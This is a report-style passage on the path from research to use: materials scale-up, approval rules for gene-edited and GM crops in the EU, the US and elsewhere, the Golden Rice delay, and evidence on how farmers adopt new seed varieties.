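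*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites an analysis by Hao and colleagues in which natural scientists using AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. Busy scientists may be quicker to take up AI, though, and a paper is much further from a product than a prototype is. So it is still unknown whether AI has raised the number of new materials that companies bring to market.

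### Designing for the factory from the start

Some researchers think manufacture should be considered while a material is still being developed in the laboratory. More than 50 of them met in May 2025 at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado. Dreves (2025), in *AI Could Help Bridge Valley of Death for New Materials*, reports that they want to use AI to develop "born-qualified" materials, by scoring candidates on cost and ease of production from the first experiment. *Artificial Intelligence in Scalable Materials Synthesis and Manufacturing* (2025), a review, also describes the move from laboratory to factory as the main bottleneck now. It covers software that estimates what a process will cost, or finds the range of temperatures and pressures in which it works reliably.

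Simple arithmetic favours this approach. If a candidate has to pass five stages, such as scale-up and lifetime testing, and has an even chance at each, about 3% of candidates get through. Raising the chance at each stage to 60% lets nearly 8% through, about two and a half times as many. Doubling the number of candidates instead doubles the number of products, but also doubles the bill for pilot plants. In *From academic discovery to industrial applications*, Bryce Meredig of the materials software company Citrine Informatics says an investor could put $100 million into a materials company over ten years before learning whether anyone wants its product, compared with perhaps $1 million and a year or two for software.

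Developing a material for a manufacturing method that industry isn't equipped to use can delay it by years. US Air Force researchers spent years trying to make jet engine parts from titanium aluminides, which are light alloys, by pressing and heating powder. In 1975 a manager from a titanium company told them that the industry wasn't equipped for powder and that they should cast the metal instead. The researchers took until the late 1980s to develop alloys suited to casting. Airlines began flying engines with titanium aluminide blades in about 2011, some 55 years after the research began.

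Researchers could have given a model data on the casting equipment, and it could have ruled out osmium as an ammonia catalyst on supply alone. But it could hardly have predicted Bosch's problem with hydrogen, because the published literature pointed to nitrogen. Failed scale-ups, like failed syntheses, are rarely published, so a model would have few to learn from.

NIST also doubted that design and manufacturing could overlap as fully as the government planned, because in the cases it had studied, one stage mostly followed another. AI and automated laboratories have improved a lot since that report, but nobody has yet shown a born-qualified material in production.

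Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the GNoME project before co-founding Periodic Labs, prefers to look for discoveries that would matter even before anyone makes a product from them. In an interview with Latitude Media, Cubuk gives the example of a room-temperature superconductor, which would immediately allow new physics experiments. The tools built along the way, such as automated synthesis, would also be useful in themselves. That is a reasonable plan for a research company with $300 million, but power lines made from such a material would still need scale-up, lifetime tests and a price comparison with copper.

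## Approval rules for new crops and what delay costs

A breeder who uses a neural network to choose a wheat line needs the same permission to sell it as one who chooses by eye. Regulators consider whether someone altered the plant's DNA, what they changed and how the variety performs. AI therefore affects approval mainly by influencing which plants breeders make. Several countries now take only months to clear plants with a few small edits. Plants with dozens of edits, or with a gene that a model designed from scratch, can still face much slower approval, at least in Europe.

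### Three legal routes

A variety bred by ordinary crossing faces only the rules for seed. In Europe, these include official tests of whether the variety is distinct and, for field crops, whether it has value to growers. The United States requires no such tests before sale. Varieties bred with genomic selection face the same rules as other crossed varieties, because breeders use it to read a plant's DNA without changing it. *Seed Sector 2045* (Bruins, 2026) lists genomic selection among breeders' everyday tools, along with crossing and speed breeding.

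Gene-edited plants increasingly have their own approval route. The developer shows that the finished plant contains no foreign DNA and that its changes could have arisen through conventional breeding. Regulators then treat it as an ordinary variety, so it still has to pass the seed tests.

Plants with genes from species they can't breed with are usually called genetically modified, or GM, and face a full risk assessment. Developers typically have to test whether the new protein could be toxic or cause allergies, and whether the plant could harm insects or spread its genes to wild relatives. They normally need approval in each country that grows the crop and in many that import it.

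AI-designed plants can take either of the last two routes. Switching off a gene at a model's suggestion produces an edited plant. European law provides no faster route to approval for a plant with a new, model-written gene that no related plant carries.

### The European Union's new law

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with new gene-editing methods were subject to the EU's rules for GM organisms. The European Parliament and Council's *plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June, changes that. According to the European Commission, the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Edited plants remain under the GM rules until then, and the Commission still has to write much of the detail.

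The law creates a more lightly regulated group, category 1, for edited plants it treats as equivalent to conventional ones. An edit may delete any amount of DNA, but may replace or insert no more than 20 letters, unless the inserted piece comes from plants that breeders could cross with the crop. Developers may make at most three targeted changes in the coding part of any one gene, and at most 20 changes per "monoploid genome", or basic set of chromosomes. Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide don't qualify, however small the edit. The German seed company KWS points out in insideKWS's *Genome editing* that farmers elsewhere gain a lot from these traits.

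Before a field trial, a national authority has 30 working days to check whether a plant qualifies. Other countries then have 20 days to object, and the authority has ten working days to decide. The whole process takes about 11 weeks, or 18 if somebody objects and the Commission has to step in. The check involves no risk assessment, and a plant that passes doesn't need another check before sale. A company that applied on the first possible day could have its answer by October 2028. Two seasons of official seed tests would follow, so the company would probably not be selling seed before late 2030.

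All other edited plants are in category 2 and stay under the GM rules, with some concessions. For example, small companies don't pay for the validation of detection methods. The reform leaves out edited farm animals and microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*).

### A limit of 20 changes

Maize that breeds true has two identical copies of one basic set of chromosomes, so the limit seems to allow about 20 different changes. Bread wheat has three related sets, which would allow about 60. But editors often have to make the same change in all three sets, which limits them to roughly 20 genes, as in maize.

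The Category 1 limit is high enough for anything breeders have shown to work in the field. Five genes that each raise yield by 2% would fit easily. But Tan notes that CRISPR can already make several changes at once, and the limit would restrict the more ambitious idea of repairing many slightly harmful mutations. If a model found 200 of these in a maize line, each lowering yield by 0.1%, repairing them all would add about 20%, assuming the effects add up. Category 1 would allow 20 repairs, which would add 2%.

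Breeders could get round this by crossing edited plants, because the offspring of two category 1 plants keep that status without a new check. A breeder could make 20 repairs in one line, 20 different ones in another, and cross the two. But if the repairs are inherited independently, an inbred descendant has a one-half chance of inheriting each. On average it would carry 20 of the 40, no more than either parent, and the chance of carrying all 40 is (1/2)⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Breeders could combine the repairs over several generations by reading the offspring's DNA and crossing those with the most repairs, but this would use up some of the time that editing was supposed to save.

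The number 20 is also a poor measure of risk. *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that geneticists study, picks up about seven new mutations per billion DNA letters in each generation. At that rate, unedited wheat, with about 17 billion letters, would pick up over 100. Most of those mutations have no effect, whereas a developer chooses each edit for its effect, and one edit can matter more than a hundred random mutations. The Commission can revise the criteria if the science changes on what arises naturally or through conventional breeding.

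### The United States after the court ruling

In December 2024, a federal court in California struck down a 2020 rule that had loosened US regulation of engineered plants. The rule, known as SECURE, was issued by the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the part of the Department of Agriculture that regulates engineered plants that might be plant pests. It exempted some plants that could have come from conventional breeding. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the court found it arbitrary for APHIS to adopt those exemptions and to leave out its powers over noxious weeds. The court rejected a separate claim that the rule had unlawfully given public authority to private companies.

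The earlier rules are therefore back in force (Congressional Research Service, *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology*, 2026). They cover an engineered plant if it contains DNA from a plant pest or if APHIS has reason to think the plant is itself a plant pest. Many GM crops are covered because developers used DNA from a bacterium that causes tumours in plants. An edited plant with no plant-pest DNA left in it usually isn't covered, and its developer can ask APHIS to confirm this through the "Am I Regulated?" process. Coverage doesn't depend on the number of edits, so a maize plant with 200 edits could fall outside APHIS's rules even if the EU treated it as GM. Two other agencies may still be involved, one for food safety and one for plants that make their own pesticides.

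Developers must petition APHIS to deregulate a regulated plant. APHIS deregulated a Bayer maize that resists rootworm in March 2026, according to its *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Insect Resistance* (2026). Bergeson (2026) reports in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* that APHIS announced another maize petition on 9 November.

These rules may not last. In May 2026, USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked the public whether the department should keep distinguishing engineered plants from conventional ones. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reported that a narrower rule went to the White House for review in June. It would spare developers repeat reviews of products the government has already cleared.

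### England, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria

All five of these countries have separated edited plants from GM ones, provided the finished plant contains no foreign DNA.

| Country | Treatment of edited plants without foreign DNA | In place since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England | The government confirms that traditional breeding could have produced the plant; food and feed need a separate authorisation | November 2025 |
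| China | A shorter safety review, which lets low-risk plants skip the later field trials required for GM crops | 2022 |
| India | Exempt from GM approval for small edits, once a biosafety committee confirms that no foreign DNA remains | 2022 |
| Kenya | Case-by-case review, after which the regulator can treat the plant as conventional | 2022 |
| Nigeria | Case-by-case review, after which the regulator can treat the plant as conventional | 2020 |

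England's rules come from the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 and regulations made under it in 2025. They set no numerical limit on edits and require no label on food. Scotland and Wales have kept edited plants under GM law. England may have to bring its rules closer to the EU's, because in May 2025 Britain agreed to negotiate a farm trade deal in which it would follow many EU food and plant rules.

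China issued its first safety certificate for an edited crop, a soybean with healthier oil, in 2023. India announced its first two edited rice varieties in May 2025, three years after creating the exemption, but campaigners have disputed the official trial results for them. Farmers in Kenya and Nigeria have much to gain from higher yields, and both countries have also become more open to GM crops. Nigeria has approved a GM maize and an insect-resistant GM cowpea. Kenya's government lifted a ten-year ban on GM food in 2022, and opponents then challenged the decision in court.

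### What it costs to approve a GM trait

The most quoted figures come from two surveys commissioned by CropLife International, the trade association of the large seed and pesticide companies. In 2011, the consultants Phillips McDougall surveyed six developers and put the average cost of a new GM trait at $136 million over 13 years, including about $35 million for regulation. In 2022, AgbioInvestor found a lower total of $115 million, including about $43 million for regulation. Development took longer, at 16.5 years, and regulatory work took up around half of that time.

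Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to report high costs, and outsiders can't check the figures. Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007), two agricultural economists and a plant scientist at American universities, used the companies' cost data to estimate that getting one type of GM maize approved in the main markets cost $6 million to $15 million. Their estimate is older, and they probably counted fewer activities as regulatory. Costs can be lower still for a public crop that needs approval in only one country. Schiek and colleagues (2016) estimated that a blight-resistant GM potato could be developed and released in a developing country for under $2 million. Several of them were from the International Potato Center, which was developing the potato.

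Even the high figure, $43 million, is manageable for a crop like maize. A company earning an extra dollar a hectare each year on ten million hectares would recover it in a little over four years. A company selling improved cowpea seed to poor farmers could not earn that much. Approval costs are probably one reason nearly all the world's GM area is planted with soybeans, maize, cotton and rapeseed.

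Waiting can cost society more than the paperwork. If a crop would bring benefits of B a year indefinitely, and people discount the future at a rate r, a delay of d years loses

(B / r) × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^d)

If a new crop would bring benefits of $100 million a year, a five-year delay would lose about $430 million at a 5% discount rate, ten times the regulatory cost in the 2022 survey. But a review with a 1% chance of stopping a crop that would do $50 billion of damage would be worth $500 million, more than the delay loses. The two sides disagree about the chance and the damage, so this calculation can't settle the argument.

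### Golden Rice

The best-known case of delay is a rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and weaken their resistance to infections. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer added genes from daffodils and a bacterium to rice and published the result in 2000. The grain contained too little beta-carotene to help much, but in 2005 scientists at Syngenta raised the level up to 23-fold by replacing the daffodil gene with one from maize.

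The International Rice Research Institute and its Philippine partner then bred the trait into local varieties. In 2013 protesters destroyed one of the trial plots. A more serious problem emerged the following year, when the institute announced that its leading version yielded less than comparable local rice. Indian researchers later found that in this version the inserted DNA had landed in a gene that helps control root growth, leaving the plants stunted. The breeders had to go back to another version.

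They applied for Philippine approval in 2017. The government cleared the rice as food in December 2019 and for planting in July 2021, and farmers began growing it on a small scale. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine. The farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others had argued that the government had neither shown that the crops were safe nor arranged to monitor them properly. The court agreed that the science was unsettled and applied the precautionary principle, which treats uncertainty as a reason not to go ahead. Government agencies appealed to the Supreme Court.

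Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that the delay in India led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. They also calculated that the government's inaction was rational only if officials perceived costs of at least $199 million a year in approving the rice. That sum measures the opposition's political influence and is not evidence that the rice was dangerous.

Their estimate assumes that the rice was available from the early 2000s. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover object that it was still failing in breeders' plots years later, so regulators and protesters can't have kept it from children. This criticism seems right for most of the decade in question. If a workable variety existed only from about 2017, and India had then taken as long as the Philippines to approve it, the same yearly loss would total about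 0.6 million life-years.

The yearly loss is uncertain too. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006) estimated that Golden Rice could save India from 0.2 million to 1.4 million healthy life-years a year, depending mostly on how many people ate it and how well their bodies used the beta-carotene. Other remedies for vitamin A deficiency also reduce the benefit. In the Philippines, the share of young children short of vitamin A fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, during a campaign of supplements and fortified food.

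Potrykus replies that regulation slowed the breeding itself. GM approval applies to one particular insertion of DNA, so a team with little money tends to commit early to a single version, and this team had to start again when its choice proved bad. Strict conditions on field trials also slow the discovery of such faults. So regulation may have caused some of the delay that Stone and Glover attribute to biology, though nobody has worked out how much. Even if it caused none of that delay, the formal review took over four years, and the court then overturned the result.

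### The case against lighter rules

Editing tools sometimes cut in the wrong place or leave behind unintended DNA. In 2019 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration found bacterial DNA, including genes for antibiotic resistance, in cattle that a company had edited to be hornless. The company had reported no unintended changes. The EU law guards against this particular error by requiring developers to show that no foreign DNA remains.

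Supporters of lighter rules point out that conventional breeding is imprecise. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations since the last century, and have released over 3,000 varieties that way, mostly without special safety tests. The French food safety agency ANSES replied in 2023 that a similar number of mutations doesn't imply a similar risk, and that the EU's equivalence criteria lacked a clear scientific basis. The EU's food safety authority defended the criteria in 2024. ANSES has a point about counting mutations, but that is a reason to assess the trait, whichever method produced it, since a conventionally bred potato can also turn out to be toxic.

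Patents may be the stronger objection. Under European plant variety rights, breeders can use a competitor's variety as a parent and sell the result. If the variety contains a patented edit, they may need a licence to sell any offspring that carry it. A small breeder could have to check every parent for others' patents. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that companies can't patent traits or sequences that occur in nature, and that farmers keep the right to save and replant seed.

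The law relies mostly on disclosure. Applicants must list the patents they know of on a plant and declare whether they are willing to license any they hold on fair terms. Other patent holders can make this declaration voluntarily, and nobody verifies any of these statements. A year after the first products go on sale, the Commission must study the effects and, if they are harmful, propose stronger measures. By then companies may have built their breeding around the patents. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) calls the law a model that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long wanted, a description that won't reassure small breeders.

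Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, though they won't lose their certification over accidental traces. They fear the expense of keeping their supply chains separate. The law should help by requiring an "NGT-1" label on seed and a public database of edited plants, but it requires no label on food, and shoppers won't see the one on seed. Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe overlooked the seed label when he told AgNavigator that there would be "no labelling or traceability requirements whatsoever".

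Laboratories can't distinguish some edited plants from conventional ones with the same DNA, a fact legislators considered important. This makes a food label harder to enforce, but organic labels also rely on paperwork rather than laboratory tests, and many shoppers value them. A voluntary "not edited" label could rely on the seed database in the same way.

Some objections come from inside the farm trade. When the United States adopted its 2020 rule, the grain and feed industry warned that the rule provided too little transparency and could disrupt exports. A country that still treats edited crops as GM may turn back shipments containing them. European farm organisations mostly take the other side. Their umbrella group, Copa and Cogeca, called the new law a "landmark decision" (Agriland, *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*).

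### How much time lighter rules have saved

The longest official record of how long regulators take to reply to developers comes from the United States. APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026) gives the average time the agency took each year to tell developers whether a plant was regulated or exempt.

| Period | Rules | Average reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015–2020 | Original | 129 to 326 days |
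| 2021–2024 | Lighter 2020 rule | 61 to 98 days |
| 2025 | Original, restored by the court | 28 days |

Replies were therefore fastest under the older law. The agency had set a target for faster replies and issued 69 that year, about four-fifths of them for edited organisms. Some of the improvement that supporters credit to the 2020 rule may likewise have come from better administration. The gain may not last, since the same presentation shows that the office has lost 23% of its staff.

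APHIS has cut its timetable for petitions on GM plants from 15 months to six, partly by dropping an environmental analysis that it now argues the law never required. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year it had completed only one petition, for an orchid, so the new timetable had barely been tested on food crops.

Lighter rules may have a larger effect on who applies. Small and medium-sized companies made 21% of American petitions between 1992 and 2020, and 80% of requests for the equivalent review under the 2020 rule. After the old petitions came back, these companies made three out of ten. That is a small sample, and cheap editing tools also brought in small companies over the same period. In 2015, Argentina became the first country to adopt separate rules for edited crops. Whelan, Gutti and Lema (2020), who had worked in its regulatory system, found that edited products there also came from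 a wider range of developers than GM ones, and moved towards the market faster.

The approval process for an edited crop can be quick, but bringing the crop to market can still take years. A Japanese company notified the government in December 2020 of an edited tomato rich in a compound said to lower blood pressure, and was selling the fruit by September 2021. The American company that became Calyxt learned in 2015 that its edited soybean was not regulated. It sold the first oil from the soybean in 2019, after spending most of those four years multiplying seed, signing up farmers and finding buyers.

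These reforms save the most time for edited plants that would otherwise have gone through the GM route, where regulatory work took about eight years in the 2022 industry survey. Wheat and maize chosen by genomic prediction gain nothing from the reforms, because they only need to pass the seed tests.

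## Which new seeds farmers take up

Once officials approve a variety, farmers still have to choose it over the seed they already grow. In much of Africa and South Asia, farmers grow varieties released 10 to 20 years ago. Randomized trials show that the right new seed can raise harvests on small farms, partly because it lowers farmers' risk, which leads them to invest more. But some of the farmers with the most to gain live too far from a seed shop, and many could increase their harvest more with fertilizer or water than with a newer variety.

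### Hybrid maize in the United States

The economist Zvi Griliches gave the classic explanation of how farmers take up new seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied hybrid maize, which American companies began selling on a large scale in the early 1930s. In almost every area, the share of maize land sown with hybrids followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it approached a ceiling. The logistic formula describes such a curve:

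P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

*P* is the share in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *b* is the speed, and *a* sets the starting date. An area goes from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years if *b* is 1, and in eight years if *b* is 0.5.

Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10% of their maize land by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't reach that level until after 1948 (Griliches, 1960, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*). Southern farmers adopted hybrids later because good ones for their region began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell the most seed.

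Profit also explained how fast farmers switched. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than older varieties nearly everywhere, so they added the most grain where yields were already high. At 15%, a farmer harvesting 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 bushels an acre, while one harvesting 20 gained three. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, hybrids levelled off at 30% to 60% of maize land because they weren't profitable on the poorer fields. Griliches thought such ceilings could rise as hybrids improved. Nearly all American maize was hybrid by the time Dixon published *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (1980).

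Sociologists had explained the same history by farmers' education, status and personality. Griliches found that living standards did not help explain the differences between states, but conceded that poor people and poor maize land were so often found together that their effects were hard to separate. His explanation also works better for regions than for individuals, since it does little to explain which farmer in a village adopts a new seed first.

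### The age of the seed in farmers' fields

The usual measure of how quickly farmers replace their varieties is the average number of years since release, weighted by area. American farmers grow maize varieties that are three to five years old on average. In 13 African countries, CIMMYT found an average of 15 years. AGRA's *Accelerating Crop Variety Replacement Rates in Africa* (2024) cites an average of 14 years across African crops, from about ten for bananas to 21 for faba beans.

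Farmers often don't know the official name of the variety they grow. In Nigeria, farmers' answers suggested that improved varieties covered 43% of maize land, but DNA tests showed at least 67%, according to *Drivers of transformation of the maize sector in Nigeria*. Jaleta, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Varietal Adoption, Turnover, and Concentration for Major Crops in Ethiopia*, therefore relied on DNA from grain in farmers' fields. The Ethiopian figures below come from that study.

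| Crop and place | Year | Average age of varieties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maize, 13 African countries | 2013–14 | 15 years |
| Maize, Ethiopia | 2017 | 16.5 years |
| Wheat, Ethiopia | 2019 | 12.5 years |
| Teff (a cereal), Ethiopia | 2021 | 14.4 years |
| Common bean, Ethiopia | 2021 | 28.2 years |
| Wheat, India | 2009 | 12 years |
| Main rice varieties, Nepal | 2011 | Over 20 years |

The South Asian figures are the oldest and may be out of date. They also don't show the large differences within the region. Later estimates for Indian wheat ranged from 7.5 years in Punjab to 19 in Rajasthan.

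If breeding raises the yield of the newest varieties by 1% a year, compounded, a farmer growing a ten-year-old variety could harvest 10% more by switching to the newest. With a 15-year-old variety, the gain would be 16%. On a field that yields two tonnes per hectare, about the average for African maize, these gains would add 0.2 to 0.3 tonnes per hectare every year.

Cutting the average age from 15 years to five would therefore add about 10% to yields with no improvement in breeding. If AI instead doubled the breeders' progress to 2% a year, but farmers still waited 15 years, the same 10% gain would take about 25 years, including that wait.

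Data from real farms support the idea that newer varieties yield more. Ndegwa, Nyangau and colleagues (*Is newer better?*, 2025) surveyed 4,160 Kenyan households and found that maize varieties up to five years old yielded 360 kilograms more per hectare in the main season than varieties over 20 years old. They weighted the data to make the two groups of farmers comparable, but farmers who buy new seed may still differ from the others in ways the survey missed.

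The two groups of varieties are at least 16 years apart, so the gain is at most about 23 kilograms a year. Conventional breeding of tropical maize for Africa gained about 109 kilograms a year in trials. A likely reason is that trial plots get more fertilizer and better care than most farmers can provide.

*Variety age and maize yield in Zambia* reports that the advantage of newer maize was greatest under drought, heat, late planting and low fertilizer use. This is encouraging because poor farmers often face these conditions. But newer varieties did no better against pests and diseases. Households headed by women were growing varieties two to three years older than those grown by other households.

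Farmers can be quick to adopt their first improved variety and slow to replace it. Kenya's first maize hybrid spread faster than hybrids had in the American Corn Belt, but a hybrid from 1986 later dominated for decades, as *Maize Hybrid Change on Household Farms in Kenya* describes. This also fits Griliches' argument about profit, because the first hybrid offers a large gain all at once, while replacing a five-year-old hybrid raises yields by only about 5% if breeding adds 1% a year. Farmers may not notice a 5% gain when yields also vary with rainfall.

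### Flood-tolerant rice in Odisha

The best evidence on what a new variety does for poor farmers comes from the Indian state of Odisha. Swarna is a popular rice there, and Swarna-Sub1 is nearly identical but carries the flood-tolerance gene *Sub1A*.

*Technological Innovations, Downside Risk, and the Modernization of Agriculture* (Emerick, de Janvry and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in 128 flood-prone villages. In June 2011, the researchers gave five farmers in each of 64 randomly chosen villages five kilograms of Swarna-Sub1 seed, enough for 0.1 to 0.2 hectares. They compared these farmers with others in the same villages and in the remaining 64. The recipients got a sheet explaining the variety, but no advice on how to grow it.

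That September, floods covered about 40% of the plots. Dar, de Janvry and colleagues (2013), in *Flood-tolerant rice reduces yield variability and raises expected yield*, found that Swarna-Sub1 yielded about 45% more than Swarna after ten days under water. The advantage peaked at about 0.7 tonnes a hectare after 13 days. Without a flood, the two varieties' yields did not differ significantly. Earlier trials had suggested a larger gain of one to two tonnes a hectare under long floods, perhaps because they mostly flooded younger plants, in clearer water.

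The following year there was almost no flooding, so the new gene should have made no difference. But the farmers who had received the seed harvested 283 kilograms a hectare more than the others, a gain of 10%. They had spent about 10% more on fertilizer and planted about 10% more land. They were also 36% more likely to take out a loan and a third less likely to scatter seed by hand instead of transplanting seedlings. Transplanting takes more work but gives a higher yield. The extra spending was only about 37% of the extra revenue.

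Emerick and colleagues think the main reason is that farmers faced less risk. Farmers who buy fertilizer lose that money if a flood destroys the crop, and the new rice made this less likely. Yields also rose on plots where these farmers grew other varieties, so a better response to fertilizer from the new seed can't be the whole explanation.

They estimate that the added investment accounts for at least 43% of the variety's total benefit. They assumed that a plot floods in 19% of years and that the gene saves two tonnes each time, which averages 380 kilograms a year. Dar and colleagues measured a saving of 0.7 tonnes on farms. With that figure, the average falls to under 140 kilograms a year, and the added investment accounts for about two-thirds of the total benefit.

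This benefit would not show up in a breeder's trial, where every plot gets the same fertilizer, which suggests that breeders who use AI to find genes for flood or drought tolerance could help farmers more than the trials indicate. However, 24% of the farmers who received the seed had stopped growing the variety by the second year, mostly because water had stood on their fields for over two weeks and killed the crop despite the gene.

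### Drought-tolerant maize

Maize is most vulnerable to drought around flowering. CIMMYT and its partners used conventional breeding to develop varieties that cope better with dry weather at that stage. *Bundling Genetic and Financial Technologies for More Resilient and Productive Small-scale Agriculture* (Boucher, Carter and colleagues, 2021) reports a three-year randomized trial of these varieties in Mozambique and Tanzania. Some farmers could buy the seed, some could buy it with insurance, and a control group was offered neither.

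A mid-season drought cut the control farmers' yields by about 25%, and their yields were down by about as much the next year because they had less money to invest. The drought-tolerant seed prevented both losses. It couldn't protect against worse disasters, which halved yields, so the insurance covered those. According to UC Davis' *Genetic and Financial Innovations Improve Resilience in Mozambique and Tanzania*, the insurance added 20% to the price of the seed and provided replacement seed the next season if yields fell by at least 35%. After a severe loss, the seed and insurance together raised the next year's yields by 60%.

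Farmers who had seen a benefit from the seed or insurance invested more afterwards. Those who had a good season were more likely to cut back, because they had paid extra and seen no benefit. In Odisha, if each year has a 19% chance of a flood and the years are independent, 53% of farmers would go three years without a flood, and so without seeing a benefit.

*Drivers of transformation of the maize sector in Nigeria* cites a finding that drought-tolerant maize reduced the chance of food scarcity by 84%. That figure is much less reliable than the results of the randomized trial, because farmers who choose better seed may also be better off in other ways.

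### Farmers with high returns and no seed

Kenyan field trials found that hybrid maize and fertilizer raised yields by 40% to 100%, but many farmers didn't use them. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, argued that average gains were misleading. Using surveys from 1996 to 2004, Suri estimated how much each group of farmers would gain from hybrid seed, including those who never planted it in those years. Gains averaged about 60% but ranged from nothing to about 150% across the groups.

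A small group of farmers had the highest potential gains from hybrid seed but did not use it because they lived far from seed and fertilizer sellers. A larger group gained less but planted hybrids every season. A third group gained almost nothing after costs and planted hybrids in some seasons but not others. At least 30% of households started or stopped using hybrids between one survey and the next.

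The 150% estimate for farmers who never used hybrids depends on a statistical model, so it is less certain than a trial result would be. But if it is roughly right, persuading every farmer to buy hybrid seed would waste money on some, while bringing a shop closer to others could more than double their yields. Griliches compared whole regions, so he couldn't see these differences between neighbouring farmers.

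### What keeps new varieties out of the field

Even an excellent variety doesn't help farmers unless someone multiplies and sells its seed. Ethiopia registered 19 common bean varieties in the five years before 2021, and Jaleta and colleagues found none of them in 130 samples from farmers' fields. The most widespread bean, Mexican-142, dates from 1973. Farmers can save bean seed from their own harvest, so a company may sell each farmer a new variety only once. Hybrid maize loses most of its advantage when farmers replant saved seed, so companies have a reason to keep supplying it.

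Regular seed sales don't guarantee that farmers get new varieties, though. Ethiopian seed producers were still multiplying a maize hybrid from 1993 that covered 20% of the improved maize area in 2017. Farmers knew it, and it grew well in many places. Khed, Jaleta and Krishna (2024), in *Wheat seed delivery pathways and varietal turnover in eastern India*, argue that researchers trying to explain why old varieties persist usually study farm households and neglect the networks that deliver the seed.

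Some of the seed on sale is bad. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017) bought hybrid maize seed in Ugandan markets and estimated that less than half of it was authentic. Barriga and Fiala (2020) followed maize seed through the Ugandan supply chain and blamed poor storage and handling more than fraud. Whatever the cause, a farmer whose seed germinates badly has reason to distrust the next new variety.

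Farmers are often short of money at planting time. In Mozambique and Tanzania, local seed cost about $13 a hectare, while improved seed cost $63 to $100, and most farmers bought no fertilizer. In a Kenyan experiment that Suri describes, offering farmers fertilizer just after harvest, when they had cash, increased its use about as much as halving the price did.

Risk also makes it harder for farmers to buy better seed. If the crop fails, a farmer who spent $80 on seed is worse off than one who spent $13, even if the better seed is profitable on average. Insurance can help, but policies often cost over 150% of the average payout, and few small farmers buy them without a subsidy.

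Farmers also eat and sell what they grow. Taste and resistance to storage pests influence which maize African farmers keep, according to *Breeding climate-resilient maize for food security in semi-arid sub-Saharan Africa* (Mwamahonje, Mtanda and colleagues, 2026). Sorghum farmers care about the grain's colour and price. Breeders who select mainly for yield may produce a variety that performs best in trials but sells badly. *Maize variety traits for different needs* reports that Kenya has released over 80 stress-tolerant maize hybrids in 15 years. With so many available, farmers may also struggle to tell them apart.

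Finally, a new variety may need more nitrogen or water than the field can supply. Fertilizer is expensive in much of Africa, and it brings little return when the rains fail. Breeders can help by selecting plants grown in poor conditions. Mwamahonje and colleagues cite maize lines that tolerate low nitrogen, the best of which yielded about 20% more in crosses than some widely used commercial lines.

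### Better seed or better use of present seed

In Odisha, Swarna rice yields about 3.3 tonnes a hectare on farms without flooding and five to six tonnes in agronomic trials. The seed is the same, so the gap of about two tonnes comes from soil, water and management. Closing the whole gap would raise yields by 50% to 80%. Breeding that raises yields by 1% a year would take 40 to 60 years to add that much.

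Farmers wouldn't want to close the whole gap, because closing the last part costs more in labour and fertilizer than the extra grain is worth. Agronomists often treat about 80% of potential yield as a practical limit. If the trial yields are close to the potential, Odisha's farmers would still harvest four tonnes or more at that limit.

The gap is wider for African maize, which yields about two tonnes a hectare, roughly a fifth of its potential. Replacing 15-year-old varieties with new ones would add about 0.3 tonnes a hectare if breeding raises yields by 1% a year. Microdosing, or putting a small amount of fertilizer beside each plant, raised yields of millet, sorghum and maize by an average of 68% in an analysis that Mwamahonje and colleagues cite. The same increase would add almost 1.4 tonnes a hectare to a two-tonne yield, though the average includes very poor fields where 68% is little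 grain.

Water makes a similar difference. African rice yields four to six tonnes a hectare on irrigated lowland and 1.5 to 2.5 on rain-fed lowland, according to *Genetic progress in rice yield*. Irrigated farms also have better soil and use more fertilizer, which probably explains part of the difference. Only about a fifth of the rice land in sub-Saharan Africa is irrigated.

Breeding matters more where farmers already use their seed well. Wheat farmers in Punjab and Haryana, in north-western India, have little to gain from better management, so they need varieties with higher yield potential. In the eastern states of Bihar and Jharkhand, present varieties could yield 50% to 100% more with better management. Late sowing is one cause of this gap, and each day's delay lowers wheat yields in eastern India by about 58 kilograms a hectare.

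For many of the poorest farmers, better crop management offers more than new seed does. But the two are hard to separate in practice. In Odisha, having better seed led farmers to use more fertilizer without being told to.

### Where AI can help

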